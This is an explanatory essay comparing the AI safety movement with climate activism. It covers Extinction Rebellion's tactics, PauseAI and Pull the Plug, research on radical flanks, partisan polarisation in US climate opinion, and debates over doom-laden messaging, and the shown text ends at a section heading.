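# What AI safety advocates draw from the climate movement's successes and failures

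## Why do AI safety advocates look to climate activism, and should they protest like Extinction Rebellion?

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, policy groups and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Their fears range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons to the loss of human control over systems more capable than people, which many believe could end in human extinction. Most want governments to regulate the companies that build the most powerful ("frontier") models. Some want those companies to stop building stronger models, at least until there is good evidence that people can control them.

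For most of its history, the AI safety movement has sought change from the inside, through expert advice, lobbying, and jobs in government or at AI companies. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, credits insiders with transparency rules in President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates models, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Much of this proved fragile. The Trump administration rescinded the order, the EU prepared to dilute and delay its act, and in August 2025 a network of political funds with AI industry backers launched with more than $100 million for candidates friendly to its agenda.

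These setbacks strengthened the case for a mass movement, in which large numbers of people exert organised public pressure through protest, local campaigns and votes. Climate activism is the nearest model, since it also confronts a global danger that grows out of profitable industries, and some AI campaigners learned to campaign there. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, which wants to halt frontier development, began in environmental policy. He concluded from the oil industry's record that campaigners should not trust companies or let them set the narrative. The hardest choice climate activism raises for AI campaigners is whether to break the law. Extinction Rebellion (XR), a climate group founded in Britain in 2018, became known for civil disobedience, which is deliberate, public and nonviolent lawbreaking for a political cause. AI campaigners disagree about whether that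 worked and whether it would work for them.

### How alike are the two problems?

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, compared AI risk to climate change in Second Thoughts' 2023 *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. Just as heat waves, drought and rising seas all follow from greenhouse gas levels, targeted misinformation, job losses and a machine takeover would all follow from growing AI capability. In both cases many parties contribute to the cause, and making them all stop takes government action, up to international agreements. Newman also expects the remedies to be similar. Carbon pricing proved hard to enact and often had many loopholes, so climate progress came through a messy mix of subsidies, efficiency standards and research grants.

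Some of the differences on Newman's list make AI the harder or more dangerous problem, and others make it easier to address. Scientists can measure global warming objectively, but they can't do the same for AI capability, and AI risk is even harder to measure. AI will probably change faster than the climate, perhaps much faster, and at worst it could kill everyone. Newman sees no plausible warming scenario that bad. But AI safety measures would cost very little compared with the many trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the world's energy system. Many AI researchers also openly admit the danger, whereas few people in the fossil fuel industry did so for much of the climate movement's history.

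The point about cost is weaker than it looks. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, makes a version of it in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), where he says that asking companies not to develop the next generation of AI is easier than asking people to stop using energy. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a career climate campaigner, argues that the case for restraint is harder to make for AI, because its benefits are large and its builders are actively pursuing them, whereas nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. A pause might cost little money but forgo large benefits, and a government would weigh both. The same essay does consider AI more tractable in one respect, because it involves a handful of companies and a dozen or two states that matter, rather than billions of emitters.

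Falling technology prices also helped the climate movement, and AI campaigners cannot count on similar help. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as when Newman wrote, and governments could mandate green technology only once the public would accept its price. Some of the climate movement's gains are therefore due to cheap solar panels rather than activism. Newman thinks safe AI is unlikely ever to beat unsafe AI on economic merit. Dahlgren is more hopeful about politics, and suspects in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that the bottleneck in both fields is political will rather than a lack of technical solutions. If so, public pressure would help address it.

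One person who works on climate and follows AI argues more bluntly that many of these parallels are true, but that they mainly show how hard it is to act wisely on a fast-moving problem under deep uncertainty and give advocates little to act on. The objection has some merit, since advocates have drawn opposite lessons from the same history. Newman concluded that "panic is not a good strategy" and that advocates should spend years building organisations and relationships with people in power.

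### The case for a mass movement

Also in 2023, the writer Erik Hoel argued that AI safety advocates should copy what works for climate activists, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". Nobody in 1970 had a foolproof plan for the climate, he argued, but activism was still the correct move. His approach has the merit of not waiting for a perfect policy. But it assumes that panic and outrage worked for the climate movement, and whether alarm mobilises people at all is disputed.

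Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credits the climate movement's variety of tactics, according to Transformer. Some groups worked to make phrases like "climate emergency" mainstream. Others ran local campaigns, bought shares in energy companies to press them from within, or helped to elect green candidates. The movement held together because all these groups wanted to slow and reverse global heating. The groups concerned about AI are also varied, but they lack a shared aim. Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about extinction have little to do with one another, and Rogers wonders whether they could ever agree on a single goal.

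*Notes from the other existential risk* argues for a movement because disasters alone did not force governments to act on climate change. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced nothing in proportion to the problem, though people in climate circles had long believed that a big enough disaster would bring action. The essay draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change needs a crisis that destabilises the system, a disruptive movement that challenges the people in charge, and ideas ready to replace the old ones. Climate had plenty of crises and ideas but for a long time lacked a powerful movement, and things began to shift only when school strikers, divestment campaigners and elderly Swiss litigants joined in. In the essay's account, AI governance has a growing stock of policy proposals and has had a warning shot in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI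 and the AI platform Hugging Face, but it lacks the people who would keep up the pressure after news coverage fades.

Krznaric's scheme is easier to fit to past events than to test, and its parts are not independent, because a crisis can bring people into a movement. Foot reports that in September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days of news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Three years earlier, two people had attended the group's first protest, Miller and the organiser.

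### Extinction Rebellion's method and record

XR had a specific theory of how protest changes policy. Supporters would block busy roads and bridges for days, so that a capital city could not ignore them. Hundreds would refuse police orders to leave and accept arrest, showing the public that ordinary people thought the problem serious enough to risk a criminal record. The arrests would also fill cells and courts, so the authorities would have to either tolerate the blockade or lock up large numbers of sympathetic people, and either choice would make news. Coverage would raise public concern about the climate until the government had to negotiate. XR wanted this to lead to a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people would hear evidence from experts and then decide policy, free of the electoral fears that hold politicians back.

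Extinction Rebellion based its estimate of how many people it needed on the work of the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In her data on campaigns since 1900, no nonviolent campaign failed once 3.5% of the population actively took part. In Britain, that would be more than two million people. But the campaigns she studied sought to topple governments or expel occupiers, often under authoritarian rule, so they are a doubtful guide to changing one policy in a democracy.

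The method came closest to working in 2019. In April of that year, XR held several sites in central London for more than a week, and police made over 1,000 arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons passed a motion declaring a climate emergency. In June the government made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal target, and Commons committees then commissioned a citizens' assembly on how to reach it. These steps fell short of XR's demands for net zero by 2025 and an assembly with the power to decide rather than just advise. XR also can't claim all the credit for them. School strikes were spreading at the same time, and in October 2018, before XR blocked its first bridges, ministers had asked their official climate advisers to review the emissions target.

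XR's protests later drew a backlash. In October 2019 commuters at an east London station dragged XR protesters off the roof of a train, and in 2022 and 2023 Parliament passed laws that widened police powers over disruptive protest. Some activists have also waited years for a verdict. Extinction Rebellion UK's *News UK window-breakers trial postponed* (2025) reports that five people accused of breaking windows at Rupert Murdoch's newspaper offices had their trial postponed until November 2026, about four and a half years after the action.

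At the start of 2023, XR announced that it would move away, for the time being, from public disruption as its main tactic. It would prioritize attendance over arrest and try to bring very large crowds to Parliament. It has continued to protest in the streets. In September 2026, its supporters marched through London banging pots and pans behind a giant casserole to demand that the government publish a full national security assessment of the climate crisis (Extinction Rebellion UK, *Extinction Rebellion protesters take to the streets*, 2026). AI campaigners who propose to protest like XR therefore need to specify whether they mean its disruptive tactics of 2019 or its more recent marches.

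### What AI groups have copied

PauseAI adopted XR's marches but does not allow members to engage in any illegal activity. Stop AI, a smaller American group, follows XR's 2019 approach of breaking the law in protest, and police have arrested its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Civil disobedience also has supporters on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, where *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* cites Ende Gelände, a German movement that occupies coal mines.

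In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. Climate activists in several countries had used the same tactic to pressure governments, but the AI strikers targeted companies. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that protesters create pressure by "coming every day, by actually being annoying".

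The group that borrows most directly from XR is Pull the Plug, which XR co-founder Frieda Lurken and former film story editor Harry Atkinson set up in Britain at the end of 2025. It adopted XR's last demand almost unchanged. Its *About Us* calls on the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, and promises that the group will set one up itself if ministers prefer to listen to lobbyists. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* notes that movements on climate and economics have often proposed such assemblies but have rarely made much headway. The group describes itself as nonviolent, and its disruption has so far been modest. In September 2026 one of its activists stood up and halted a panel at a London AI event, as Anadolu's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi* reports.

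Turnout at AI protests has grown from a very low base. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest ever held specifically on AI; Pull the Plug put the day's total, including an assembly afterwards, at 500. On 21 November, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC to Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports about a thousand marchers, while Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports hundreds. XR, which is best known for protests that end in mass arrests, joined in on 5 December. According to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026), XR and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people along the same route behind giant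 heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

### Do radicals help moderates?

A road blockade might help the cause even if few people like it. A movement's most confrontational groups can help or harm its moderate ones, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The best recent evidence, most of it from the climate movement, suggests that they help.

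Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all, one on animal rights and one on climate. Every participant in an experiment read the same description of a moderate group, while the description of a more radical group in the same movement varied. When the radical group used radical tactics, such as property destruction, participants saw the moderates as less extreme and identified with and supported them more. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

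In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek, Cathy Rogers and colleagues looked for the same thing outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.9%. Because awareness of the protest wasn't randomly assigned, its link with support doesn't prove that one caused the other.

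Neither study measured a change in the law. For evidence of one, Rogers points to Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group itself said it had failed. But according to Social Change Lab's research, it massively raised the profile of insulation, after which more moderate groups gained traction and won policy changes. A single case cannot show what would have happened without the blockades, and Social Change Lab has an interest in protest as a subject, but the sequence of events is consistent with the experiments.

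Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, accepts much of this research but denies that it helps AI safety. He argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that radicals help moderates only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. The designs of both studies support him on the importance of this condition. Simpson and colleagues described two separate groups in writing, and Friends of the Earth had been a familiar name for half a century before Just Stop Oil existed. AI safety organisations have no such standing with the public. A protest may be the first thing many people hear about the field, and critics can point to funders that campaigners and policy institutes share.

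Violence makes the distinction more urgent. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI. Rogers, who defends disruption, grants that violence can tarnish a whole movement. The evidence for a radical flank comes from blockades and written descriptions of imaginary groups, and it gives no reason to think attacks on people would help.

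PauseAI's ban on lawbreaking is a sensible but partial answer to Leicht, because it lets outsiders see a clear difference between PauseAI and groups that break the law. The ban also means that PauseAI hopes to be the moderate group and leaves radical protest to people it cannot control.

### Leicht's case against a movement, and the replies

Leicht's other objections would apply even to a movement of law-abiding marchers. A movement holds together around a fixed demand, but in AI policy the useful demand keeps changing. If campaigners had organised in earlier years around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations for training a model, their platform would have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their followers because everyone could see the death toll, but there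 is no such public number for the risk of extinction. A movement that no longer has a clear demand is also easy for other causes to take over. Fears about jobs, inequality and the environment have far more popular appeal than arguments about loss of control, and they would gradually come to dominate.

Leicht adds that organisers could undermine the support they already have. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht believes they did so because the opposition looked genuinely grassroots. If a few known funders paid to build a movement, opponents could dismiss it as manufactured.

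PauseAI can answer the objection that its demand changes. Its British branch has asked companies for the same thing for three years, not to develop the next generation of models. Because "next" moves with the technology, the demand does not expire as a fixed threshold does. It is also vague, and a treaty would have to define it, which brings back the problem Leicht describes when the movement hands over to lawyers. The sign-ups of September 2026 are hard to attribute to organisers manufacturing support, because they followed a burst of alarming news. However, signing up takes little effort, and about a thousand people marched two months later.

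The December march gives some support to the worry about capture. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, and its listed grievances included misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and data centres, but not extinction or loss of control. The activist who interrupted the London panel in September spoke of a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone together with data centres causing drought. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, says the safety camp and the wider anti-AI camp cannot agree even on the facts about data centre water use. But Pull the Plug was never a safety group, and PauseAI UK held its own march two weeks earlier with its own demand, so "capture" does not quite describe what happened in London. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI Global, told the February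 crowd that people with quite different concerns had all arrived at the same conclusion, "slow down". This could be the single goal that Rogers thinks a varied movement needs, though a trade unionist and a researcher worried about extinction may not mean the same thing by it.

A critic on the EA Forum has called PauseAI's imitation of climate groups premature for another reason: climate activists had a scientific consensus behind them before they began protesting. AI campaigners have no comparable consensus. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* itself cites a 2021 survey of 44 researchers who work on existential risk from AI, whose estimates of the danger ranged from 2% to 98%, with a median of 32.5%. Miller replies that many of the world's top scientists agree that the risk is real. Campaigners can fairly say that experts take the danger seriously, but they cannot say that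 experts broadly agree on how large it is, as XR could about warming.

Speed is the other difficulty, and sympathisers raise it too. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by an advocate with long experience of campaigns on emissions and inequality, describes another struggle of the people and the experts against corporations and governments. It judges that such a struggle is slow at best and that there is probably no time for it. Even the growth PauseAI UK hopes for would take years. A scenario in *One year of PauseAI UK* has its protests doubling in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister commits to opening talks on a global pause. Starting from the 300 people of February 2026, the protests would reach a million at about the end of 2032, though November's crowd was ahead of that schedule if it did reach a thousand.

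Leicht would rather see narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as artists on copyright or workers on jobs, and names Encode, a youth organisation, as the example to follow. Missteps by such groups would do less damage to the safety organisations, and the groups can win on a particular issue without holding a coalition together. But it is unclear whether they could ever win a pause, which is PauseAI's main goal.

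## Will AI risk divide voters by party, as climate change did in the United States?

A lasting pause on frontier AI would probably need a treaty, which the United States could ratify only with the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Neither party is likely to win that many seats, so many AI campaigners dread partisan polarisation, in which a person's party predicts their view on an issue. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that this had happened with climate change in the United States, and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". Whether campaigners can avoid it depends on what divided Americans over climate change and how much control activists had over those causes.

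### How climate change became a party issue

Members of Congress had split by party on environmental votes for decades, but for a long time their voters did not follow. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) reviews research from the 1970s to the 1990s in which party had at most a modest effect on how much Americans cared about the environment. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried, but they disagreed more when pollsters mentioned taxes, public spending or the role of government.

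Since 1997 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The table gives the percentage of each party who said yes. The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
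|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 2001 | 61 | 49 | 12 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 34 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |
| 2016 | 75 | 41 | 34 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

Until 2008 the gap grew mainly because Democrats became more convinced. Republican belief fell by only six points from 1997 to 2008, then by thirteen in the next two years. The parties also disagree about what to do. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87% of Democrats but only 31% of Republicans think the federal government does too little about climate change.

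Industries that stood to lose from climate policy worked to bring about this partisan divide. Dunlap and colleagues describe a "denial countermovement" of fossil fuel companies, business lobbies, conservative think tanks and their donors, sympathetic media and a few contrarian scientists. It became more active in 2009, when President Barack Obama and a Democratic Congress made a national climate law look likely. Groups with secret donors helped turn the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, against the proposed law.

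Most voters do not study climate science and learn what to think about it partly from politicians and commentators they already trust. Political scientists call these signals elite cues. Gallup dates the widening gap between the parties to the late 1990s. Conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh attacked the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut emissions, and the best-known advocate for climate action was a Democratic vice president, Al Gore. Guber tested this explanation by comparing poll respondents by how well they said they understood global warming. Party differences emerged only as people became familiar with the issue, and so with what their leaders thought of it. More publicity could therefore increase division. Guber tentatively suggests that Gore and other activists emboldened their opponents. Between the release of Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006 and 2010, the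 share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 77% to 59%, mostly because Republicans changed their minds. But those years also included a deep recession and the leak of climate researchers' emails, so the film may have contributed little to the decline.

The proposed solutions to climate change (carbon taxes, regulation and international agreements) fitted what Democrats already believed about government, while the Republican Party was coming to oppose regulation in principle. Climate activists could have done little about that shift, which affected other environmental issues too. Guber found that by 2010 the parties were also divided over air pollution and the loss of rainforests.

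### The lessons advocates draw

De Simone distrusts AI companies because of the example of firms such as Exxon, which, he told Transformer, "knowingly lied about the effects of fossil fuels". He added that some people in AI safety still sort AI companies into good guys and bad guys, although all of them are in the same race. The charge against Exxon is well founded. From the late 1970s, its own scientists forecast global warming accurately while the company publicly stressed doubt. Lobbying is the closer parallel with AI, since a company can admit a danger and still fight the laws meant to contain it.

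PauseAI US tries to stay out of party politics by welcoming anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of openness is not enough and that advocates must also keep quiet about other causes. It suggests that if an astronomer found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, but posted about zoning reform between television appearances, the audience would start to doubt that the asteroid was real.

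The essay argues that AI safety cannot avoid politics, because it asks governments to license companies, control computing power and sign treaties. It calls this "load-bearing" politics and everything else, from immigration to the Middle East, "hobby politics". It also claims that hobby politics puts off people who do not already agree, and that the whole movement loses credibility along with the speaker.

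The essay argues that a universal message, such as not wanting everyone to die, is no guarantee against a partisan split. Climate activists spoke of saving the planet for everyone's children, and their issue still divided voters by party. Industry spent decades presenting it as a left-wing hobby, the solutions resembled things the left already wanted, and activists confirmed the suspicion by taking up one unrelated cause after another. The essay concludes that support from both parties is unstable, since opponents will try to break it, and that keeping it takes constant work. On this account, AI safety is especially exposed because regulating technology companies sounds left-wing and many people already associate the movement with the left.

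The essay ends with three rules. Safety organisations should endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety, and take no positions on other issues. The more public a person's role, the less they should say about their other causes. And the movement should recruit champions on both the left and the right.

Climate research supports the premises about industry and solutions much better than the one about activists' side causes. The partisan gap had already reached 34 points by 2008, a decade before the school strikes and Extinction Rebellion, and the essay gives no examples of undisciplined activists from those earlier years. Neither Guber nor Dunlap and colleagues treat activists' views on unrelated issues as a cause. Gore's prominence fits the rule about champions better, because it suggests that who delivers a message matters at least as much as what else they post online. Activists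 lose little by staying silent on unrelated issues, and doing so may help, but the climate record gives no reason to expect a large effect.

### Objections from inside the movement

One reader of the essay responded by citing Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, who posts about foreign politics, child development and petty disputes over terminology. Anyone who reads his posts can tell that he also considers climate change an existential threat. The essayist replied that Stallman is a poor communicator who has repeatedly damaged his own causes.

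Others deny that polarisation explains slow progress on emissions at all, and say that the argument treats an international problem as a story about American politics. In many countries the parties are closer together on climate than they are in the United States. One commenter on the essay says that even prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, divide about evenly over climate action. The commenter expects AI safety to split nationalists from internationalists instead of right from left.

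These critics are right that American polarisation cannot account for the world's emissions. Dunlap and colleagues list other reasons Congress failed to pass a climate law under Obama, including the recession, the low priority the administration gave it at first, and environmental groups' preference for corporate partners over grassroots support. But the United States matters more to AI than to the climate. It produces only about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide but has most of the leading AI companies, and a deadlock in Washington would leave them largely unregulated at home.

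Another commenter wants an open alliance with the left. The commenter argues that people who worried about AI but disliked the left went to work at AI companies and helped them race, and that a left-wing movement would have taught them to distrust the profit motive. The essay's author answers that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that does not work, which contradicts the belief that it is powerful enough to be dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders, who speaks openly about existential risk, is one exception. The author also notes that Republicans will hold the presidency until at least the 2028 election, which matters greatly to anyone who expects dangerous systems before then.

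Some advocates would accept a partisan split if it brought one party firmly to their side. Strong support from half the country might achieve more than mild support from everyone, because a committed party can act when it next wins power. Climate policy offers some evidence for this. In 1997, when voters were barely divided by party, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from cuts. The largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed with no Republican votes. But Republicans cut back much of it in 2025, which shows the weakness of relying on one party. A pause in AI development lasting one presidential term could still be valuable if it covered the most dangerous years, but it could not replace a lasting treaty.

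There is also experimental evidence that partisan messages would bring in fewer active supporters than this strategy needs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested competing political narratives about AI and automation in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The narratives moved policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less likely to take political action such as signing petitions. They also reduced polarisation, because support for the more extreme petitions fell. The experiment was about AI's economic effects, and messages about extinction might work differently.

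### What divided state legislators

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how party lines first formed around AI in American state legislatures. In late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, they surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states, only about 2% of those they contacted. They also traced the debates over AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

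Legislators in both parties agreed that there was a problem but disagreed about remedies. About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant party difference, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and only 38% favored formal government regulation, compared with 67% of Democrats. The parties also disagreed where AI involved an issue that already divided them: 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

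The debates followed the same pattern. Idaho's bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After some legislators objected, the bill's Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule opening the software to public inspection. The bill passed unanimously. The bail industry, which such software threatened, had lobbied for the bill. In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties agreed that employers must tell job applicants when AI analyses their video interviews. Two years later, a proposal to make some employers report applicants' race drew Republican opposition. In Colorado, a 2021 law on discrimination in insurance pricing set insurers against civil rights groups and passed on party lines. The next year, a Colorado law restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes after six academics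 supported it and the companies opposing it found few allies.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI stayed bipartisan as long as its supporters could present it as a new problem, propose mild rules, call on trusted experts and keep it away from issues already associated with one party. They call this last tactic "subsystem shopping", which means choosing the policy area with the most favorable politics. They also warn that some of the agreement was shallow, since Republicans may have backed weak rules to prevent stronger ones, while Democrats saw them as a first step.

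This finding is more troubling for AI safety advocates than the one about hobby politics. Licensing, mandatory testing and a pause are the kind of strong government action that divided the legislators, so an organisation could stay silent on every other issue and still set off a partisan fight with its main demand. However, the study covers only bills that became law, and none concerned catastrophic risk, which might persuade more Republicans to accept strong rules than discrimination did.

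### What the polls show so far

Worry about AI does not yet follow party lines. In Pew polling published in November 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. These figures are encouraging for campaigners, but the parties were just four points apart on climate change in 1997, so similar levels of worry about AI today do not rule out a wide gap in ten years.

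*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican and Democratic officials disagreed less about what AI would do than about whether government should regulate it. Republicans were less supportive of regulation in general and of specific policies on safety, fairness and unemployment. But the gap showed some signs of narrowing, and by 2023 a majority of the Republican officials favoured government regulation. Polls that set AI's dangers against the risk of losing a race with China are a harder test of agreement between the parties than questions about worry, just as climate opinion divided sooner over taxes than over concern for the environment.

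Voters' trust in regulators is separate from their support for regulation, and it can change with the president's party. Pew found in 2025 that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, at a time when a Republican president would have appointed the regulators. A Democrat who distrusts those regulators may still want strict rules.

The parties have diverged most clearly in their opinions of AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' views of OpenAI grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in May 2026. This may have more to do with the company's political connections than with AI risk. It still matters to campaigners, because voters who come to see an AI company as one party's ally may judge proposals to restrain it along party lines.

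Disputes over data centres could bring the climate divide into AI politics more directly. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how parties in 33 national parliaments argue about AI and work, notes that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the best-known figures on the American left, have introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres. If opponents of data centres talk mainly about carbon emissions, they will be asking Republicans to act on an issue that most Republicans do not consider serious. But people in both parties oppose data centres. NPR Illinois (2026) reported that legislators in most states wanted to regulate AI and curb data centres, and quoted the political scientist David Primo saying that big technology companies had "scrambled the typical ideological alignments". Conservatives can object to data centres over electricity bills and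 local control without accepting any claim about the climate. Environmental arguments are therefore a risk mainly if the public comes to identify the movement with them, which is one form of the capture by other causes that Leicht fears.

### Industry money and party leaders

If elite cues divided voters over climate change, what politicians say about AI may matter more than today's polls. Part of the AI industry is already trying to influence politicians. Leading the Future, a network of political funds launched in August 2025, is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. It promised to support candidates who share its agenda and oppose those who do not. It has separate arms for backing Republicans and Democrats, whereas the campaign against climate policy came to rely on Republicans. If this works, the parties may agree to leave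 AI largely alone, and AI safety advocates would lose even without polarisation.

Republican leaders have not settled on a position. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and a Democratic colleague, Richard Blumenthal, proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI. The "second cause" essay also names Senator Marsha Blackburn, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and the former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene as Republicans seriously worried about AI. President Donald Trump called AI "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024, but his administration has since opposed much AI regulation and voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI.

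Trump's statements on AI risk in autumn 2026 were mixed. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the word that climate sceptics had used about global warming. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Republican voters can find support for almost any view of AI risk in what their leaders have said. On Guber's evidence, voters are likely to divide by party once those leaders agree on a position and the public learns of it.

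## Do warnings of catastrophe move people or exhaust them?

Many AI safety campaigners lead with warnings of human extinction. Critics who think the climate movement shows this to be a mistake often fail to separate three complaints that each need their own evidence: that the warning is false, that it makes people feel helpless even if it is true, and that people hear it so often that they stop listening.

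Michael Mann, an American climate scientist, has made two complaints about doomism, which is the belief that catastrophe is all but certain and action nearly useless, or messaging that conveys that belief. In 2017 New York magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", David Wallace-Wells's account of worst-case warming. Mann objected that it exaggerated parts of the science, including the near-term danger from frozen methane. In a Washington Post article with Susan Joy Hassol and Tom Toles, he also argued that doomsday scenarios can do as much harm as denial, because both give people a reason to do nothing.

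Mann can call climate doomism false because future warming depends mostly on future emissions, which people can still cut. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI, where expert estimates of the danger vary enormously. Someone can also believe that extinction is likely without being a doomist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of the danger, expects advanced AI to kill everyone if companies build it, but he campaigns for an international ban, so he does not treat action as useless.

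The belief that nobody can stop or shape AI is a closer match to climate doomism. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, argues against this belief because talk of inevitable change hides the human decisions and power behind that change. People can hold the belief without fearing extinction, and it suits AI companies.

### Newman's advice on messaging

Steve Newman worries mainly that doomer messaging makes people feel helpless. He writes in Second Thoughts that it "pushes people away" and encourages depression and inactivity. His example of how not to communicate is Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, in which he proposed that nuclear powers accept some risk of nuclear war if necessary to prevent large AI training runs. Newman agrees that a risk of nuclear war is the lesser evil if advanced AI would certainly kill everyone, and he finds the premises at least plausible. But Yudkowsky did not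 take readers through that reasoning, barely acknowledged how drastic his proposal was and did not discuss alternatives. Time's readers had to absorb in one page an argument that specialists had been discussing for years. A writer could correct these faults without softening the warning.

In *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action* (2022), Charles Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries. Climate anxiety was associated with worse mental wellbeing in 31 countries, but also with more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 and more activism in 12. The survey cannot show causation, but it gives little reason to think that anxious people do less. As evidence that fear paralyses people, Newman quotes the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who noticed that stories about climate anxiety are mostly not about people who go on to take action, but news stories are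 a poor sample of anxious people.

Newman recommends describing AI risk as "a problem we can work at" and giving people something constructive to do now. He also wants early wins, even minor ones, because he thinks they gave climate policy momentum. Requiring companies to watermark AI-generated content could be one, if a robust watermark existed. Some campaigners fear that small wins reduce the pressure for further action, but Newman sees no sign of this in the history of climate policy.

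Hopeful messages need a plan, though. *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion that included a survey of 2,774 adults, tested five messages about AI policy. A hopeful message that named no plan and nobody to carry one out did well at first, but lost its appeal when people thought about it. This supports Newman's call for concrete steps more than his call for optimism.

### How 1.5°C became a cliff edge

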